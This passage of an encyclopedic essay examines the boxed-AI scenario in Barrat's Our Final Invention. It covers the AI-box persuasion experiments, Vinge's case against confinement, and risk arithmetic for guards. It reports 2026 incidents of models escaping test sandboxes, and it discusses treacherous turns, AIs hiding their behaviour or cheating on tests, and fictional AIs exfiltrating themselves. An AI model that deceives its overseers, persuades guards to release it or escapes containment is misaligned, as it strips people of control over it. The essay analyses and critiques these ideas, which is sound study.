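Fear of a rival is probably the hardest appeal to resist. The guard only has to believe that somebody else is about to release a worse AI, not that this one is kind, and there may be no way to check from inside the facility. The fear also makes breaking the rule seem like the guard's duty. People already find this argument persuasive without an AI making it. The Spectator's article guesses that the heads of AI companies tell themselves that if they don't build superintelligence, someone else will.

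How much any of this matters depends on who can open the box. Suppose there are five guards, each with a 10 percent chance of giving in. If any one of them can connect the machine, the chance that it gets connected is 41 percent. If all five have to agree, it is one in 100,000. These figures assume that the guards decide independently, which colleagues who hear the same argument and discuss it with each other do not. Even so, Barrat's "small group of stubborn AI makers" could be a very strong or very weak defense depending on the rule they follow, which he doesn't specify.

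The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted any such defense twenty years before the book. Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

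Vinge's prisoner is no wiser than we are. It only has more time. At Vinge's ratio, ten years of its thought take a little over five minutes for its masters. But it learns about them only as fast as they talk. If they take a minute to type a reply, it waits almost two years for each one, so most of its planning has to rely on very little new information about them. This makes it harder to find out what will persuade a particular person. The delay matters much less to a machine like the Busy Child, which read a great deal about people before its makers cut it off from the internet.

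Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, so human competition would favor the dangerous ones.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether a person could keep an AI in its box. He played the AI in a private text chat, and someone who believed a box could hold an AI played the gatekeeper. He agreed to pay the gatekeeper if he failed to talk his way out. Nathan Russell, who stood to win $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who stood to win $20 in July, both let him out.

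The two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set, and said he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI's player may say anything within the game, including lies, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count, and neither does accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time and may not consult friends, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

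Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for it, but if they don't know what happened, they can't convince themselves it wouldn't happen to them. The secrecy also means that no one can check whether the method would work on a real guard. For instance, a gatekeeper might have let the AI out because its win would teach the public a useful lesson, a motive a real guard wouldn't have.

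*AI-Box Experiment*, a short history of the games, counts five tests, of which the AI won three and the gatekeeper two. The gatekeepers were far from a random sample, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Even with a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the AI's success rate would run from about 15 to 95 percent. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence."

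Even a few games can refute the claim that nothing typed on a screen could make a person open the box, because some people who said this about themselves then opened it. A human played the AI and had about two hours, which suggests that a superintelligence with months would do better. But the gatekeeper in a game risks only money and knows that nobody will die.

The AI's player won some later amateur games and lost others. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes playing both roles and changing Yudkowsky's rules after finding them lacking. In the discussion of a game that the AI's player lost, *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, one reader proposed answering every offer with "That might very well be so, but I won't let you out either way". The reader thought a guard who did this properly would just be bored for two hours.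 Ignoring the AI may be the guard's best strategy, but it would defeat the purpose of building a superintelligence.

### Losing just once

Barrat remarks that the humans "have to lose just once," so even a small daily risk adds up. If the chance of failure each day is p, the guards hold out for n days with probability (1 − p)^n. With a daily risk of 0.1 percent, they last 1,000 days with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that they fail at some point in that time is 63 percent. Cutting the daily risk to 0.01 percent lowers the chance of failure over the same period to just under 10 percent.

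The calculation fits a long imprisonment better than it fits the story, in which the crisis seems to last days. Over two days, a daily risk of 0.1 percent comes to only 0.2 percent. To reach 63 percent in two days, the daily risk would have to be about 39 percent. Barrat therefore needs an extremely persuasive AI because small risks don't have time to add up.

It also assumes that the risk is constant and that each day is independent of the others. If the guards learn from experience and the daily risk halves every hundred days, the total never rises above about 13 percent, however long they keep watch. If the AI is the one that learns, the risk climbs instead. Independence is doubtful too. We may be unsure whether these particular guards are the kind who give way, and in that case every quiet month is some evidence that they are not. (It is weaker evidence if the AI is playing dead.)

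Saying "once" also assumes that nobody can undo an escape. That is reasonable for an AI that can hide copies of itself around the world, but it may be false for a less capable one.

### Talking less, switching it off, or stopping

The makers could reduce the risk by letting the AI say less. If it may answer only one yes-or-no question a day, it sends out 365 bits in a year, about as much information as 45 characters of text. That leaves little room to charm anyone or to describe a cancer cure, so the makers would be under pressure to ask for more. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if people act on it without being able to check it.

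Switching the machine off would certainly work while it runs on only one computer, and Barrat implies this by having the AI take care not to alarm its makers into unplugging it. But they would have trouble knowing when to do it, since an AI that understands the danger will try not to give them a reason, and people who have spent years on a machine will be reluctant to destroy it on a suspicion. Switching it off will no longer work once the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

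Barrat wants to avoid the situation. He writes that a handful of people should never be in a position where their actions decide whether many others die, and that the makers should settle how an ASI will be disposed towards humans before they build it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator that states should be ready, as a last resort, to bomb data centers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the same magazine that the danger was "crap", that AI has no goals of its own, and that people would have time to stop a malevolent one. Vinge had taken the danger seriously but thought a ban would fail, because automation gives such a competitive advantage that laws against it merely ensure that somebody else gets there first. An enforced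 treaty is meant to meet that objection, but no one has yet shown that states would agree to one.

### Containment in 2026

AI companies have now dealt with escapes, though not by superintelligences. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI models got out of their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access during tests, but they didn't have to outwit a human guard because people had given them an internet connection by mistake.

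*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live access, giving them a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and a halt order stops a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For Vinge's prisoner, 35 seconds would be about thirteen months. Present models are nowhere near that fast, and OpenAI was able to pause, change its methods and start again, so at this level of ability people can recover from a failure of containment.

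Barrat's scientists connected the Busy Child to the internet while it was growing and cut it off when it became dangerous. OpenAI does nearly the reverse, keeping its models offline in training and giving them access to the world when it sells them. Companies now sell agents that browse the web, run commands and edit code, because these abilities make them worth more to customers. Such an agent doesn't need to persuade anyone to connect it. Its makers rely on its training, on monitoring and on limits on what it may access. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent with simple measures such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses.

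## How the story was received and used

The first reviewers of *Our Final Invention* mostly praised or criticized the book's argument and passed over its opening story. Gary Marcus, who objected to Barrat's account of the drives, doesn't mention the Busy Child by name, and neither do Seth Baum and Louie Helm.

### Reviews of the book

Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He disclosed in his review for Scientific American's guest blog, *Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?* (Baum, 2013), that he knew Barrat personally and that the book cited his research. He was also an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which the book discusses at length.

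Baum praised the book's clear, plain language and welcomed it as a counterweight to Kurzweil's optimism. Barrat was convinced that humanity was headed for trouble, but Baum was "not so sure". He argued only that a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact and deserved far more attention than it got, a claim that doesn't depend on the Busy Child scenario being likely.

Baum thought the book was weakest on solutions, which it covered in about half a chapter, and Helm made the same complaint. Baum suggested designing safe AI and stopping people from building dangerous AI, perhaps starting with a ban on high-frequency trading. He agreed with Barrat that fighting a superintelligence after it had escaped would be hopeless.

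Matt Miller, a radio host and newspaper columnist, brought the book to a general audience by interviewing Barrat in *Our Final Invention?* (Miller, 2013). In his introduction, he admitted that the subject could sound like "the ravings of a crank". To counter that impression, he pointed to prominent people who were worried, such as Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Tallinn also endorsed the book, and the publisher's page prints his endorsement beside those of MIRI's director and a former president of the institute. Much of the early praise therefore came from people who already shared Barrat's fears.

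John Walker's review is a better test of whether Barrat could persuade a sceptic. Walker, a programmer since the days of punch cards, wrote in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), on his personal website, that the phrase "artificial intelligence" still made him think of cow dung. He also noted that Barrat wrongly credited Newton with the second law of thermodynamics. Yet he found it hard to see why human-level machines would not lead to an intelligence explosion, and the book left him "oddly ambivalent".

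In *Is Skynet inevitable?*, a review for the magazine Reason, Bailey called the book terrific. He described a machine, much like the one in its opening story, that makes itself millions of times more intelligent than a human and "will not want to stay in the box". He compared it to Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, and wrote that Barrat thought such an outcome practically inevitable. Barrat is more careful in his first chapter, where he uses Skynet as an example of how not to think about AI and calls extinction likely only if people fail to prepare.

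### Who uses the name

The publisher offers "The Busy Child" as the book's sample chapter, so people can read it without buying the book, but almost no one seems to have adopted the name. One exception is a class activity at Roanoke College in Virginia, which lists "the busy child" among the terms to learn, alongside the intelligence explosion and the AI-box experiment. Students then imagine being in a prison guarded by talking mice, and say how they would feel about their captors and how they would try to escape.

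The exercise introduces the problem of confinement well. But the question about feelings encourages students to attribute their own dislike of prison to the machine, which is the weak point of Barrat's analogy. Students also have to consider how probable a dangerous superintelligence is, and the analogy with mice doesn't help them estimate that.

### Shermer's retelling

The closest retelling is in Michael Shermer's 2024 article in Skeptic, the magazine he founded. Shermer retells the story to reject it. He follows Barrat's plot from the machine's growth to the nano assemblers and ends the retelling with a cue for dark music.

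Shermer leaves out the name, the two days, the mice and the guards with their one rule. He also writes that nobody could pull the plug, because such an intelligent machine would have anticipated the attempt. In Barrat's chapter, the makers can still unplug the machine while it is in the box. The omissions matter because several of Shermer's seven reasons for doubt concern how careful the makers would be and how much time they would have.

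### Whether a machine would want anything

Shermer first argues that evolution gave people anger, fear and disgust as quick guides to survival, and that an AI would not need them. He also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's criticism that stories like Barrat's "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thinks AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

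Barrat answers most of this criticism in his text. His AI feels no boredom, ill will or love. It takes resources because they help it reach its goal, whatever that is, so it doesn't have to enjoy power. Barrat could also call Pinker's gentler AI anthropomorphic, since it has a human psychology.

But some of Barrat's wording deserves the charge of anthropomorphism. He writes that advanced AI "will seek self-determination and freedom from humans", then says in the next sentence that it won't have humanlike motives. His publisher advertised an AI with "survival drives much like our own". In *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, John (2016) found the same inconsistency later in the book. Yudkowsky corrects Barrat for assuming that a superintelligence would share a human emotion, yet Barrat afterwards supposes that an AI would find it "horrifying" to learn that it lived in a virtual world. John,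 who broadly agreed that AI is dangerous, called the book a "rhetorical tract" by someone who had made up his mind before he started.

Shermer also quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who holds that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings. Chorost argues that once it has them, human rewards and punishments will teach it morality, and by the time it could cover the Earth with solar panels it would know that this was wrong. However, a chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything. An AI could also know that people think something is wrong without caring about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the separation between intelligence and goals explicit in the "orthogonality thesis" of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) explains the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more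 or less any final goal. Logically, an agent as intelligent as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass.

Punishing a captive AI for bad behavior may also teach it the wrong lesson, because an AI that expects punishment has a reason to hide what it is doing as well as a reason to behave well. The Busy Child, for example, considers playing dead.

Shermer also hopes that an AI with moral emotions would have the good ones too, such as altruism, and that reasoning would widen its concern for others. He adds that it would need to bargain for goods in an economy that people run. Barrat allows that a machine might love us and want to protect us, but calls this "far from guaranteed", because machine intelligence will not evolve in an environment that rewards empathy. Bargaining encourages cooperation only while each side needs the other, as in Barrat's parable, where the prisoner makes the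 mice generous offers because they hold the keys.

### Whether the makers would be so careless

Pinker also argues that such scenarios are self-refuting. He says they depend on people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet "so moronic" that they would give it control of the universe without testing it. They also depend on an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

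Barrat's scientists don't give the Busy Child control of anything. They disconnect it, guard it and agree never to connect it again. But the only tests Barrat mentions are the IQ tests that the program gives itself, and the scientists don't think about friendliness until it is probably too late. Pinker is right that this is careless. Barrat makes the carelessness believable by having the program seem harmless until it suddenly becomes dangerous. Better testing might not have saved the scientists, because testing a program as intelligent as a rat reveals little about the superintelligence it will become, and the superintelligence could cheat on the tests.

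Pinker's point about misunderstandings doesn't fit the story, because the Busy Child understands its makers well enough to plan how to deceive them. His point better fits the popular picture of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it uses up the planet. But even that AI might understand what people meant and make paperclips anyway, because that is its goal.

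### Whether there would be time

Shermer expects people to have time to notice an unforeseen motive and reprogram the machine. Bostrom uses "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has behaved well because it was weak becomes strong enough to stop behaving well. Shermer thinks there would be warning signs before such a turn. He argues that technology has never produced a utopia or a dystopia, and that even rapid progress has left time to think about ethics.

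Barrat would reply that his scientists have two days, that the AI may hide the signs, and that it would resist reprogramming. The acceleration researchers have measured in 2026 has taken months, so Shermer has the better case on speed. He is less convincing about the signs. A treacherous turn is dangerous because the AI has a reason to give no warning, and extra months help little if people don't notice anything wrong.

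His argument from history also depends on which period he chooses. Fourmilab looks further back and notes that every species of the genus *Homo* less intelligent than ours is extinct, though Neanderthals may not have been less intelligent. Neither his examples nor Fourmilab's include a machine more intelligent than the people who made it.

### Winfield's five ifs

Shermer ends his case with an objection from Alan Winfield, an engineering professor who helped write a set of principles for regulating robots. Winfield says disaster requires a chain of five ifs:

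1. People build an AI equivalent to a human.
2. It acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself into a superintelligence.
4. It starts, "accidentally or maliciously", to consume resources.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

He concludes that the risk is improbable, though not impossible.

If the steps are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. A chance of 87 percent at each step is enough to make disaster about as likely as not. The number of ifs alone therefore doesn't show how likely disaster is, and Winfield gives no probabilities in the passage that Shermer quotes. Splitting one step into two also lengthens the chain without making the outcome less likely.

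The steps are probably not independent either. An AI that has redesigned itself into a superintelligence must have understood a good deal about how it worked, so the second step adds little doubt beyond the third. A superintelligence would also be harder to unplug than a less capable machine.

A common cause can greatly change the chance that all five steps happen. Suppose each step has a 90 percent chance if intelligence is easy to increase and a 10 percent chance if it is hard. If the two cases are equally likely, each step on its own still has a 50 percent chance. But the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5, or about 30 percent, more than nine times the figure for independent steps. Dependence can also reduce the risk, for instance if makers who have watched a machine improve itself are more prepared to switch it off.

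Winfield's figure would also cover only one route to disaster. An AI could design a better successor, as Good imagined, without rewriting itself, or people could use a less capable AI to do great harm. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), which Baum co-wrote, starts from a chain similar to Winfield's, in which people create a "seed AI" that improves its own hardware or software. The model leaves out other AI scenarios, though Baum and his co-author acknowledge that these might also do great harm. Winfield's fourth "if" also omits Barrat's case, in which the AI takes resources deliberately but without malice.

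Barrat writes that many organizations in many nations are trying to build AGI, so more than one group may run the risk. If twenty projects each had an independent 3 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 46 percent. It would be lower if the projects all depended on the same uncertain step, such as whether anyone can build a human-equivalent AI.

### What Barrat kept

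The book introduced some readers to the dangers of superintelligence. The novelist Rob Reid, writing for Boing Boing in 2017, called it the "gateway drug" that got him thinking about them. On Reid's podcast, he and Barrat discussed what Barrat calls the vampire problem, which is that films have made dangerous AI so familiar as entertainment that a serious warning sounds like an official alert about vampires. The Busy Child has this problem too, since it presents Barrat's warning as a thriller.

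Scholars soon had a more rigorous book to cite, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Brundage places Barrat's book among the "journalistic books" that came before it, and judges Bostrom's clearer and more comprehensive than the earlier writing.

Quercus reissued the book in Britain in July 2023 with a new preface, in which Barrat said he was frightened and welcomed the researchers who had since raised similar alarms. The blurb, as Boost Insights reproduces it, credits him with having predicted much of the "intelligence explosion" then "ripping through our culture". That stretches Good's term, because people were building and releasing the new chatbots, and no machine had started a runaway cycle of designing better machines.

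Barrat's next book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), takes its title from a chapter of the first. East Carolina University's library catalogue lists three chapters on the explosion, from "lighting the fuse" to "countdown", and none named after the Busy Child. In his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Barrat explains Good's feedback loop without a boxed AI. He gives his machines goals, such as making paperclips or eliminating cancer, and an AI might eliminate cancer by eliminating people. These goals fill a gap in the first book, but when he adds that AI has never demonstrated common sense, he exposes his argument to Pinker's objection about elementary misunderstandings, which the Busy Child scenario had avoided.

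Reviewers differed over the new book, *The Intelligence Explosion*. Kirkus Reviews found it gripping and noted Barrat's warning that smart AIs won't stay confined to computers for long. Publishers Weekly complained that it offered few alternative views and "frightens more than it convinces".

Barrat was still discussing the basic drives in March 2026, on the podcast *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (Byford and Barrat, 2026). Two months later, in his interview with WXXI News, he reused several parts of the first chapter. He again described nanobots spreading over people "like a bloody rash", and again said that hard-bitten heroes would not save everyone as they do in films. But he did not mention the Busy Child or an isolated computer. He expected AI to copy itself across so many data centers that nobody could shut it down, and thought it might already be doing so.

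Barrat also gave a looser timetable, saying that an AI that reached human level would double its intelligence every few days or months, whereas the Busy Child does so about every five hours. At one doubling a month, a thousandfold gain takes ten months. He did not present any of this as a correction to the story, and the only error he volunteered was about who would build AGI first. When a listener complained that nanobots were science fiction, he defended himself against the charge of trying to sell books and then talked about cooperation with China.

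### Two later stories

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with an AI called Prometheus, which a secret team inside a company builds to be good at designing AI. The team keeps it off the internet and uses it to earn money from online piecework, then to make films, start technology companies and gain political power. Tegmark specifies what the AI is for, what output the team releases and how the team profits, all of which Barrat leaves open. In this opening the makers stay in control, so the danger lies in what they do with their power. A later chapter includes the scene that Barrat skips, in which Prometheus picks out a recently widowed member of the team and uses a simulation of his wife to persuade him to connect her old laptop.

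In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the makers of an AI called Sable set it to work on hard mathematical problems. Its training has given it goals that nobody chose, which explains how a machine with an innocent task could come to work against people. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, raises money and uses people who don't know what they are working for. Sable doesn't need to become a thousand times more intelligent before it escapes, so its story, unlike Barrat's, can remain plausible to readers who doubt a hard takeoff.

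The writers know one another's work. Tegmark praised Barrat's 2025 book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, in a comment reprinted on AudiobooksNow, and the book quotes Soares, according to Publishers Weekly. These links don't show that either later story borrowed from the Busy Child. Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for years before Barrat interviewed him for *Our Final Invention*, so a shared source explains the resemblance at least as well.
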